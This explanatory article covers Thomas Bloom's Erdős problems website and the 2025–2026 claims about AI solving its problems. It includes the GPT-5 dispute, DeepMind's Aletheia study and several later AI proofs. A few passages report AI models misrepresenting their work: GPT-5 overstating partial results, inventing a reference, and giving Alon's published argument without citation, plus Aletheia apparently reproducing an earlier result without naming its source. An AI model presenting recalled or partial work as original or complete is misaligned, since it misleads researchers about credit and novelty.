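# Thomas Bloom's rebuttal of 2025 claims that GPT-5 solved open Erdős problems

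## Thomas Bloom and the Erdős problems website

Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs erdosproblems.com, an online catalogue of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. In October 2025 staff at OpenAI said that the company's language model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the catalogue. Bloom publicly corrected them, explaining that the model had found existing papers that he did not know of. Much of the disagreement was about the word "open", which on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution, though many readers would assume it means that nobody has solved the problem.

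Erdős published around 1,500 papers, according to *The problem-solving legacy of Paul Erdős* (Kovač, 2025), and he often offered cash prizes for the problems he posed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult, and a nonprofit foundation still honours them. The problems vary greatly in depth. Erdős compared some to marshmallows, which give a few moments' enjoyment, and others to acorns, which require new ideas and can grow into an oak.

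### The unit fractions theorem

Bloom finished a doctorate in 2014 and works in arithmetic combinatorics, which studies the patterns a set of whole numbers must contain, given only crude information such as its size. On the University of Manchester's *Thomas Bloom* page, he gives a typical question: how large can a set of integers be before it must contain an arithmetic progression (evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 9, 13)? Erdős offered $5,000 for a related question, and Bloom and Sisask proved its first non-trivial case, for progressions of three terms. A Royal Society fellowship let Bloom work at almost any British university. He was at Oxford when he proved the theorem that first linked his name to an Erdős problem, and later moved to Manchester.

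The theorem concerns unit fractions, which are fractions with 1 on top. Bloom (2021), in *On a density conjecture about unit fractions*, proved that every set of whole numbers with positive upper density contains finitely many distinct members whose reciprocals add up to exactly 1. The simplest example is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1,

so any set that contains 2, 3 and 6 passes at once. The difficulty lies in sets that leave out the convenient numbers.

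Upper density measures how much of the number line a set fills. It is the limit superior, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. This is roughly the highest level to which the share keeps returning. The even numbers, for example, have upper density 1/2. A set can have positive upper density despite enormous gaps in which its share sinks towards zero, provided that the share climbs back to some fixed positive level infinitely often. Deleting finitely many numbers, such as all those below a billion, does not change the upper density.

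Some condition of this kind is necessary, because there are infinitely many primes but no finite set of primes has reciprocals that sum to 1. The primes have density zero, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Erdős and Ronald Graham asked the density question in 1980, alongside a question about colourings that Ernest Croot answered in a 2003 paper. Croot proved that if the whole numbers from 2 upwards are coloured with finitely many colours, at least one colour contains a finite set whose reciprocals sum to 1. Bloom's theorem implies Croot's. With ten colours, for instance, for every N some colour must cover about a tenth or more of the numbers up to N. Since there are only ten colours, one of them must do so for infinitely many N. That colour therefore has positive upper density, so by Bloom's theorem it contains a finite set whose reciprocals sum to 1.

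The implication does not run the other way, because Croot's theorem gives no control over which colour works. Paint the even numbers red and the odd numbers blue. Croot's theorem guarantees a solution in red or in blue. Bloom's guarantees one in each, and for the odd numbers one can check it by hand:

1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/15 + 1/35 + 1/45 + 1/231 = 1.

Croot's method could not prove the density result because it handled only "smooth" numbers, those n with no prime-power factor larger than roughly the fourth root of n. The remaining numbers have positive density, so a dense set could consist entirely of numbers the method did not cover. Bloom strengthened Croot's method to allow prime-power factors almost as large as n, which covers nearly all whole numbers.

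With the stronger method, Bloom could no longer aim directly for a sum of 1. Instead, the proof finds a finite subset whose reciprocals sum to 1/d, where d is a whole number from a bounded range. Removing that subset does not change the density of the set, so the step can be repeated indefinitely. Since d can take only finitely many values, some value of d eventually occurs d times. Those d subsets do not overlap, and the reciprocals in each sum to 1/d, so together they sum to 1.

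### Checking the proof in Lean

In January 2022 Bloom and Bhavik Mehta, a mathematician who had learnt some of the background from Bloom's lectures at Cambridge, began to formalise the proof in Lean. This meant rewriting it in a programming language that allows a computer to check every step.

They started with a "blueprint", an expanded version of the paper that filled in the steps mathematicians normally skip, with a diagram of which lemmas depended on which. Writing it took no knowledge of Lean, and it let them see what remained to be done. Bloom had never used Lean and learnt it along the way. In *Density conjecture on unit fractions*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Mehta (2022) credited Bloom with most of the formal statements closest to the main result and "a huge portion" of the whole formalisation. Mehta announced the completed main theorem on 12 June 2022, before the journal's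 referee had reported on the paper, and the project finished in July.

Bloom and Mehta's finished proof ran to 9,255 lines of code in five files, not counting the standard number theory results they also had to formalise. They found that perhaps the most tedious part was proving "obvious" facts in Lean. For example, they had to prove that a certain inequality holds once N is large enough, which a mathematician can see after a moment's thought.

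Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent promoter of Lean, had argued on the forum in February that success would be "an important milestone". He thought that two other mathematicians had already formalised parts of their own papers, but neither had been proving a conjecture of Erdős. In this case, Bloom would learn Lean and verify his own proof of the conjecture, with help from one member of the community. Bloom and Mehta said their formalisation was the first of a solution to a long-standing Erdős problem, and the first of any proof by the circle method, a central technique of analytic number theory. The theorem is now Problem 47 on Bloom's site.

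A successful Lean check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but a human reader still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its authors intended. In the unit fractions theorem, for example, Bloom and Mehta had to specify that "1/n" meant a rational number. If n is a natural number, Lean by default reads "1/n" as division within the natural numbers, where the answer must be a whole number, so 1/2 and 1/3 both become 0. Without their specification, the statement would have looked almost the same to a casual reader but would have been false. They judged it easy to confirm that their formal statement matched the intended theorem because the theorem is so elementary, and noted that this takes real work in some other Lean projects.

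A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new, because it tests only whether the proof is correct. Finding earlier proofs requires a search of the literature.

### A private list that became a public one

Bloom had long found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems had solutions and which ones people had forgotten. In 2010, students of the mathematician Fan Chung had launched a website collecting 170 of Erdős's graph theory problems. Bloom began a broader list for personal use in early 2023. He put it on a website mainly so he could reach it from anywhere, and hardly expected others to visit. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) dates the site's creation to early 2024. The earlier date looks right, since it comes from Quanta's profile of Bloom, and Kovač, a regular contributor to the site, said in April 2025 that the site was about two years old.

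The first version of the website held a couple of hundred problems. ChatGPT wrote the Python code that ran it, which was notable for a language model at the time.

Erdős often stated his problems loosely, so Bloom had to decide what the most sensible version was. Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that he has sometimes reworded a statement he found hard to understand or needlessly long, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed its content. Some ambiguities remain. For example, Problem 872 concerns a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers, one trying to prolong the game and the other to end it. Erdős never specified who moves first, and the answer may depend on it.

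Bloom also selects the problems, aiming to include all the *interesting* Erdős problems, an aim he calls personal and subjective. He includes any problem that had a cash prize or appeared on one of Erdős's standalone published lists. He usually leaves out a passing "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. A few entries originated with other people, but Erdős liked and repeated them.

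Bloom intended the site to be more than a record of the problems. He suspected that modern techniques unknown to Erdős could settle many of the obscure ones fairly quickly, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that marked the limits of current knowledge. In 2024, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a related argument that such databases make it easy to find a question and its latest status, so people can scan large numbers of problems for quick wins as well as spending years on one. The long list of neglected, clearly stated questions later suited AI companies too, and they began to use the site to measure their models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, describes many of the problems that AI went on to solve as obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site popularised them.

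The catalogue grew quickly. In April 2024, *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, reported 589 problems, 159 of them solved. A year later Kovač counted 946, with 333 fully solved. By August 2025 the list had close to 1,000.

Quanta Magazine reports that only 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, a longer period than the one in which the number of solved problems rose from 159 to 333. If the counts are comparable, at least 63 of the 174 additional solved problems must already have been solved when they were added to the catalogue. Some of the 111 had also been solved years earlier, and their labels changed only because somebody had rediscovered or verified the old proof.

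In August 2025, at the suggestion of colleagues, Bloom added a comment section to the site, again using code from ChatGPT. Strangers could discuss each problem on its own page, and a community formed. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, posted partial progress on Problem 1102 that November. Tao objected that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him otherwise.

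### What "open" means on the site

A problem is listed as open on Bloom's site if he knows of no paper that solves it. The label can be wrong even when Bloom has been careful, because Erdős's problems are scattered across his enormous output and their solutions are often just as scattered. A mathematician may have settled a question decades ago in a paper that almost nobody now remembers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* interprets the label to mean, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

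Bloom says in the FAQ that the database is not up to date, though that is the eventual goal. He also tells readers, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved", and advises them to search the literature themselves before they put serious effort into a solution.

The second warning appears on the pages of individual open problems at Erdős Problems, directly under the statement. Bloom writes that the open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that literature he doesn't know of may partly or completely solve the problem. He asks anyone who finds such work to add it in a comment. Problems that Bloom believes are solved do not have this disclaimer.

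Both texts come from copies made after the October 2025 dispute. The problem pages with the disclaimer date from 7 December 2025 and the FAQ from February 2026. It is unclear what warning the site carried before the dispute. An older copy of Erdős Problems labels problems "OPEN" with no disclaimer underneath, but it could date from either March or November 2025. Its simpler layout, which lacks the later filter for formalised problems, is weak evidence for March. On either date, Bloom must have added the disclaimer to those pages during 2025. If the copy is from November, he did so after the dispute.

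The missing disclaimer does not settle what the FAQ contained at the time, and no copy from before October 2025 has turned up. The advice to distrust the label could have been there all along, one click away from the problems, but Bloom could equally have written it later. The record of status changes is firmer evidence of how Bloom used the label. Well before OpenAI's staff posted about GPT-5, he had been moving problems from "open" to "solved" because someone had found an old proof.

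## The October 2025 dispute over GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across Problem 339 while browsing Bloom's site. It seemed to him too easy to be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, and they looked for more such cases.

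### The posts

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had announced the Problem 339 result on X earlier that month. He acknowledged in the post that someone had solved the problem 20 years before.

In a follow-up on 17 October, Sellke wrote that after thousands of GPT-5 queries the pair had solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then shared the news in different words in a post he later deleted. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes the post: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil added that the model had made progress on 11 more, and that all of them had "been open for decades". Other OpenAI staff, including Boris Power, repeated the claim.

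Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had "found references, which solved these problems" and which were new to him, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper solving the problem. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes Bloom correctly, but The Decoder and some other outlets misquote him as saying "misinterpretation". That word makes his reply sound milder, because a misinterpretation could be an honest misreading of his site, whereas Bloom was complaining about what OpenAI's staff had told the public.

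By 20 October the argument was largely over. Weil's post was gone, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim had apologised. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards".

### What each side had right

Sellke's post was accurate, since it claimed only that Bloom's site listed the ten problems as open, and the site did. Readers who had seen the earlier post about Problem 339 would also have known what kind of solution to expect.

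There is also a good case that the work deserved an announcement. A wrong "open" label can waste a mathematician's time, as Sawhney knew first-hand. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which OpenAI published that November, Sawhney and Sellke recall that Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that someone had already solved it, in a paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". People on Bloom's forum had also been discussing Problem 339 before GPT-5 located the answer.

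Sellke's phrase "listed as open" described the problems' status on a website, but Weil called them "previously unsolved", a claim about the state of mathematics that was false for all ten. "Open for decades" was also wrong for at least one of them. Erdős and two co-authors posed Problem 1043 in a 1958 paper, and Christian Pommerenke answered it only three years later, in 1961.

The phrase "found solutions" was a less obvious problem. It can mean finding existing solutions in the literature or working out new ones, and most readers of a post about an AI model will assume the second. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the phrase while knowing what GPT-5 had contributed. This seems fair, although the phrase would not mislead two mathematicians discussing a literature search.

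Bloom objected that OpenAI's staff had treated a note about what one person knew as a finding about the whole literature, and that they had credited the model with proofs when it had supplied references. Neither objection conflicts with what Sellke wrote, since he and Bloom agreed on the facts.

In their later account, Sawhney and Sellke also lowered the numbers slightly. One of the ten solutions covers only the second half of Problem 883, which has two parts. They kept ten of the eleven cases of partial progress and reclassified the other, Problem 1041, as the correction of a misprint in the problem's statement.

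### Problem 339

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers called bases. A set A is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of A, with repeats allowed. For example, the squares are a basis of order 4 because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares.

Erdős and Graham considered sums of exactly r members with no repeats. Some numbers cannot be made this way. For example, the only way to make 7 from at most four squares is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, which uses 1 three times. They asked whether the numbers that can be made must always have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers from 1 to N stays above some fixed positive level once N is large enough.

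A short count shows that the answer is yes for r = 2. Every large number is a member of A, twice a member, or a sum of two different members. If A has k members up to N, then at most k numbers up to N are twice a member.

- If k is less than about N/3, those two kinds cover less than two thirds of the numbers up to N, so sums of two different members must cover the remaining third or more.
- If k is N/3 or more, take the smallest member of A and add it to each of the others. This gives about k sums of two different members, which is again about a third of the numbers up to N.

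The count fails at r = 3 because sums of the form a + a + b can vastly outnumber the members of A. In *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne (2003) introduced a new method and proved that the answer is yes for every r. They also proved a companion conjecture about upper density.

The solution had been in print for 22 years, in a well-known journal, under a title that contains Erdős's name, but it was still easy to miss. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and the title does not identify which two the paper settles. The title uses the term "restricted addition", while Bloom's site refers to sums of "distinct elements", so a search for the site's wording could easily miss the paper. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne restated the theorem in a later paper on a question of Burr and Erdős, but that paper used the term "asymptotic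 basis" and identified the old conjecture only by a reference number.

Working forwards from the question was no easier, because Erdős and Graham raised it in a 100-page collection of problems that has roughly 700 citations to sort through. The 2003 paper has only eight citations in the Scopus database. Searching for the number 339 would not have helped either, since the number comes from Bloom's site and appears in none of the older literature. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found the paper on their first query.

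A specialist who knew the phrase "restricted addition" could probably have found it quickly as well. Some of the other papers were much harder to find. Problem 515 asks whether, for certain functions f of a complex variable, there is a path to infinity along which certain integrals involving f stay finite. The 1984 paper that answers it mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, so the reader has to know that the logarithm of |f| is subharmonic. The reader must also check that the paper's definition allows for points where f is zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that settled this.

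Pommerenke's answer to Problem 1043 is a brief aside between two theorems in a paper, and even the paper's reviewer for the database MathSciNet overlooked it. Most of the work behind the answer is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

These examples are evidence that GPT-5 did more than match keywords. They don't make Weil's post more accurate, because in both cases the mathematics was already in the literature.

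### How much the searching is worth

Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough" and saw "no need to describe it as something it's not", Nusca reports. He also began to use it, and he and Terence Tao were soon posting on the site when GPT-5 and other models found no existing solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a result a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

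Tao's view was close to Bloom's. At the time of the dispute, The Decoder reported that Tao thought AI's most immediate promise in mathematics was in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, and that he saw only isolated progress on hard questions. By March 2026 he was more positive, telling a conference that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics. That quotation comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in publicizing it, but it fits how Tao was working by then.

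Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he thinks it's "a mistake to say" a model is "just a search engine." Once or twice, he said, a model had pointed out a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. He also suggested why search works so well on this list. Most Erdős problems stand alone, so a solution to an obscure one has few consequences. Its author may never submit it to a journal, and other people rarely cite it.

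The early record supports all three. According to a webpage that Tao started, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly through literature search. By comparison, the 111 status changes up to August 2025 took 20 months.

GPT-5 was also fairly reliable in this role. Sawhney and Sellke gave it every open problem on the site with the same instruction, to search for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial results. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, writes in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the model rarely invented references, but he describes one occasion when it did. When he complained, it gave him a highly relevant paper but named the wrong authors.

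A more worrying failure occurs when nobody has asked for a literature search. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant argument for half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learnt that Noga Alon had published the full result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's argument was identical to Alon's, but it had cited no source. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the same question in a fresh session, it cited Alon's paper.

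### The DeepMind study of 700 problems

Google DeepMind ran the largest test of AI on open Erdős problems that winter, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Between 2 and 9 December 2025, an AI agent called Aletheia attempted all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and put forward 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, and the other 13 answered the question he intended.

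The usual summary is that Aletheia solved four problems and found old solutions to nine more, which is how Quanta Magazine tells it. The study's own categories are less tidy:

| Category | What happened | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia gave the first known answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
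| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Aletheia found that a published solution already existed | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The project succeeded as a literature search in five cases, not nine, because in the four cases of rediscovery Aletheia missed the earlier work and people had to find it. Even the two full solutions call for some caution, because the one for Problem 652 follows immediately from published results.

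Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Bloom had said much the same about the ten problems in October. Checking whether a solution was new and whether it answered the intended question took longer than any other step, and the literature caused more work than they had expected. At one point they had nine apparently new solutions, but five were dropped because of earlier work or misread questions, and none because the mathematics was wrong.

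The study also suggests that a failed search is weak evidence that no solution has been published, though such a "soft certificate" from one model is still worth having. Problems 333, 591 and 705 were almost certainly on the site in October, when Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 about every open problem. All three had published solutions, which that search apparently missed.

### Problem 1089

Problem 1089 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model discovered a result or recalled it. The problem concerns the smallest number g such that any g points in d-dimensional space determine at least n different distances. Erdős asked whether g divided by dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows.

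It does, and the limit is 1/(n − 1)!. The proof estimates the size of the largest set of points with at most s = n − 1 different distances. One good candidate is the set of points whose d + 1 coordinates are zeros and ones, with exactly s ones. These points lie in a d-dimensional slice of the larger space. The distance between two of them depends only on how many ones they share, so there are at most s different distances. The set has about dˢ/s! points when d is large. A 1983 theorem of Bannai, Bannai and Stanton gives an upper bound of the same size, so the two bounds together give the limit.

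Aletheia gave this argument and cited the 1983 theorem. Human experts on the team later found that Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark, but the team says the model never opened the 1981 paper. The 1983 sequel appears many times in its reasoning log. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without identifying the source.

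### The Christmas claim about Problem 333

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price publicly ran into the same difficulty. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted on Bloom's site a proof for Problem 333 that they had obtained with GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had solved.

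The problem concerns a set A of density zero, meaning that the proportion of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to A approaches zero as N grows. The question is whether there is always a second set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. If A contained every whole number, B would need at least about √N members up to N to produce enough sums, but a sparse A might need fewer.

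A theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman proved in 1977 implies that the answer is no. They showed that, for almost every choice of n numbers up to N, B must have at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, the chosen numbers are a vanishing share of those up to N, but n/log N is eventually larger than √N/2, so B still needs at least √N/2 members. Joining such sets at larger and larger values of N gives a single infinite set A of density zero for which no thin B works.

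Erdős and Graham posed the problem in 1980, three years after the paper that answers it. Erdős may have forgotten the theorem or not noticed that it applied.

Within hours of Barreto's post, another user, a member of the DeepMind team, pointed to the 1977 paper, which showed that the claim of novelty for the AI proof was false. The team knew about the paper because Aletheia had cited it in an AI literature search a few weeks earlier. Barreto, who also became a co-author of the DeepMind study, accepted the correction at once. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now," he wrote, "it's quite gut-wrenching." He asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature on problems marked open.

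## Bloom's judgement of the proofs AI found afterwards

From late November 2025, AI systems began to solve Erdős problems for which nobody could find an earlier solution. Bloom commented on several of these results, more often on how hard the problem had been and what people could learn from the proof than on whether the solution was new.

### Problem 124

Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system built by the start-up Harmonic, and it produced a proof in Lean within hours.

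The problem starts with a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. List the powers of each, beginning with 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every positive whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The starting numbers d must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

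The answer is yes, and a proof takes only a few lines. It takes the entries in order of size. If the entries taken so far can make every number up to their total, S, and the next entry x is at most S + 1, then including x makes every number up to S + x possible. So it is enough to show that x is always at most S + 1. For each starting number d, the powers of d already taken add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the starting numbers gives S ≥ x − 1, as required. Terence Tao pointed out that this version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

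Bloom wrote on X that the AI's proof of Erdős problem 124 was "a nice solution" and impressive for an AI to find, although very simple in hindsight. He was surprised that Erdős had missed it. Bloom wrote in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, that the problem was at the level of mathematical competitions, where AI had already done well. He also thought it might have appeared in one, in which case the solution could have been in the training data.

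His second point was that Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the one in the 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li that the announcement cited. In the paper's version, the small powers are removed from the lists, starting with 1, and the question is whether all sufficiently large numbers can still be made. The short argument fails at the first step of this version because it needs the 1. Erdős posed the easier version on his own in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that he may have miswritten the question. Bloom planned to keep the problem open on his site with the harder version as the main statement. Alexeev thought this reasonable, and agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

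Bloom also warned that "open for 30 years" does not mean anyone spent 30 years trying to solve the problem. He said that he himself had put it on the site and moved on. Kevin Weil's claim in October that problems had been "open for decades" was wrong because they already had solutions. This time the description was roughly true of the easier version of the problem, but it was still misleading about how difficult the problem was.

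Bloom had evidence that few people had ever looked at the question, so he wasn't relying only on hindsight, which can make many results look easy once somebody has explained them. When Aristotle solved a second problem, number 481, a few days later, Bloom said that AI "at the moment" would contribute nothing new to almost all the others.

### Problems 728 and 1196

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, whose Christmas claim about Problem 333 had failed within hours, had a solution to Problem 728 by 4 January 2026. They used GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto then used Aristotle to check the argument in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they learnt to present the problem as easier than it was.

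If a + b = n, then a!b! always divides n!, and the quotient is a binomial coefficient. Problem 728 asks, roughly, whether a!b! can still divide n!(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by an amount comparable to log n, excluding trivial cases. It can, for infinitely many choices of a, b and n. Nobody found an earlier proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls the problem the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". DeepMind's Aletheia had produced solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 in December, but DeepMind didn't publish them until later in January.

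Problem 1196 was a bigger step, because specialists had tried and failed to solve it. It concerns primitive sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides any other. A set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in it. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the set of all primes, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022. Problem 1196 is Erdős's further guess that the maximum score falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Lichtman tried to prove that too but got stuck.

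Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. He used one prompt, and the model took about 80 minutes. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports Tao's explanation that people had missed the proof because they all began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one." They had translated the question into probability theory, but the model kept it in its original form and applied a formula familiar from related areas.

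Lichtman said the model's raw write-up was "quite poor" and needed an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it. Lichtman also called the proof a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. When he mentioned the result to Bloom, Bloom replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?" That was much higher praise than Bloom had given the proof of Problem 124 less than five months earlier.

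Others were more reserved. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Tao thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance. These views are compatible with Bloom's, because a proof can be elegant without having long-term significance.

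Bloom was also surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using models that anyone could buy access to, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were giving his site a lot of attention.

### The unit distance problem

On 16 April 2026 Bloom published a post on his site called "Top 10 Erdős Problems", a title he describes as somewhat tongue in cheek. He explains why he wrote the post in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). AI had solved several much easier problems, and some people had wrongly concluded that all Erdős problems were trivialities that nobody had bothered to try. Bloom wanted to show that mathematicians had studied many of them intensively for decades and had developed deep techniques in doing so. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually.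 An OpenAI model disproved one of them about a month later.

It was the only discrete geometry problem on the list. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane.

Erdős asked this in 1946 and gave a good arrangement, a square grid with √n points on each side. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, so the trick is to pick a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example,

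1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24².

Each of the four ways to write 1105 as a sum of two squares gives eight steps from a grid point, allowing for order and signs, so a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns these distances into 1. With the best choice of distance for each number of points n, the grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1, for some constant c. This grows faster than n, but the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows.

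Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the exponent must approach 1 as n grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3). The version of the question on Erdős Problems, which carried a $500 prize, was whether the grid's growth rate is the best possible.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at distance 1. The simplified proof in the companion paper gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in one worked case, but any fixed ε > 0 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

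OpenAI handled this announcement differently from the one in October. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had run the literature searches and now worked at OpenAI, asked Litt to check the proof. Nine outside mathematicians, including Litt and Bloom, wrote the companion paper that OpenAI released with the result.

### How the construction works

Erdős's grid points can be treated as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. After rescaling, the pairs at distance 1 come from numbers of absolute value 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. These exist because some primes factorise further among these complex numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Using more such primes gives more numbers of absolute value 1. But the primes get larger (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on), so the grid must grow too, which reduces the advantage.

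The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system to number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding a root of some polynomial. The degree of a field is, roughly, its number of dimensions. In a suitable field of high degree, a single ordinary prime splits into as many factors as the degree, and each pair of factors provides another choice, so the supply of numbers of absolute value 1 grows exponentially with the degree.

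The points come from a window of fixed width in the field, and their number also grows exponentially with the degree. If two quantities both grow exponentially in the same variable, one is a fixed power of the other, which gives the fixed ε.

The construction could fail in two ways. First, in most sequences of fields, the numbers spread out so fast as the degree rises that the window ends up nearly empty. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which the spread stays limited. Second, the points lie in a space of many dimensions, and the proof has to project them onto the plane by keeping one complex coordinate of each. The model chose fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them, so a step of length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in every other coordinate. The share of these steps that stay inside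 the window may still shrink as the degree rises, but the number of steps grows fast enough to make up for it.

### How impressed Bloom was

Bloom called it "both surprising and impressive" for an AI to solve a problem of this calibre. He checked the prize history to see how highly Erdős had rated the problem. Erdős offered $300 in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995, for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom therefore concluded that the AI had unambiguously solved a $500 Erdős problem.

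Bloom wrote that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". He was less surprised when he learnt that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He explained that people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once. They had to be spending serious time on the problem, and seriously trying to disprove the conjecture although Erdős always said it was true. They also had to believe that other number fields were worth a long exploration, and know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the sequence of fields, to see that existing theorems would complete the argument.

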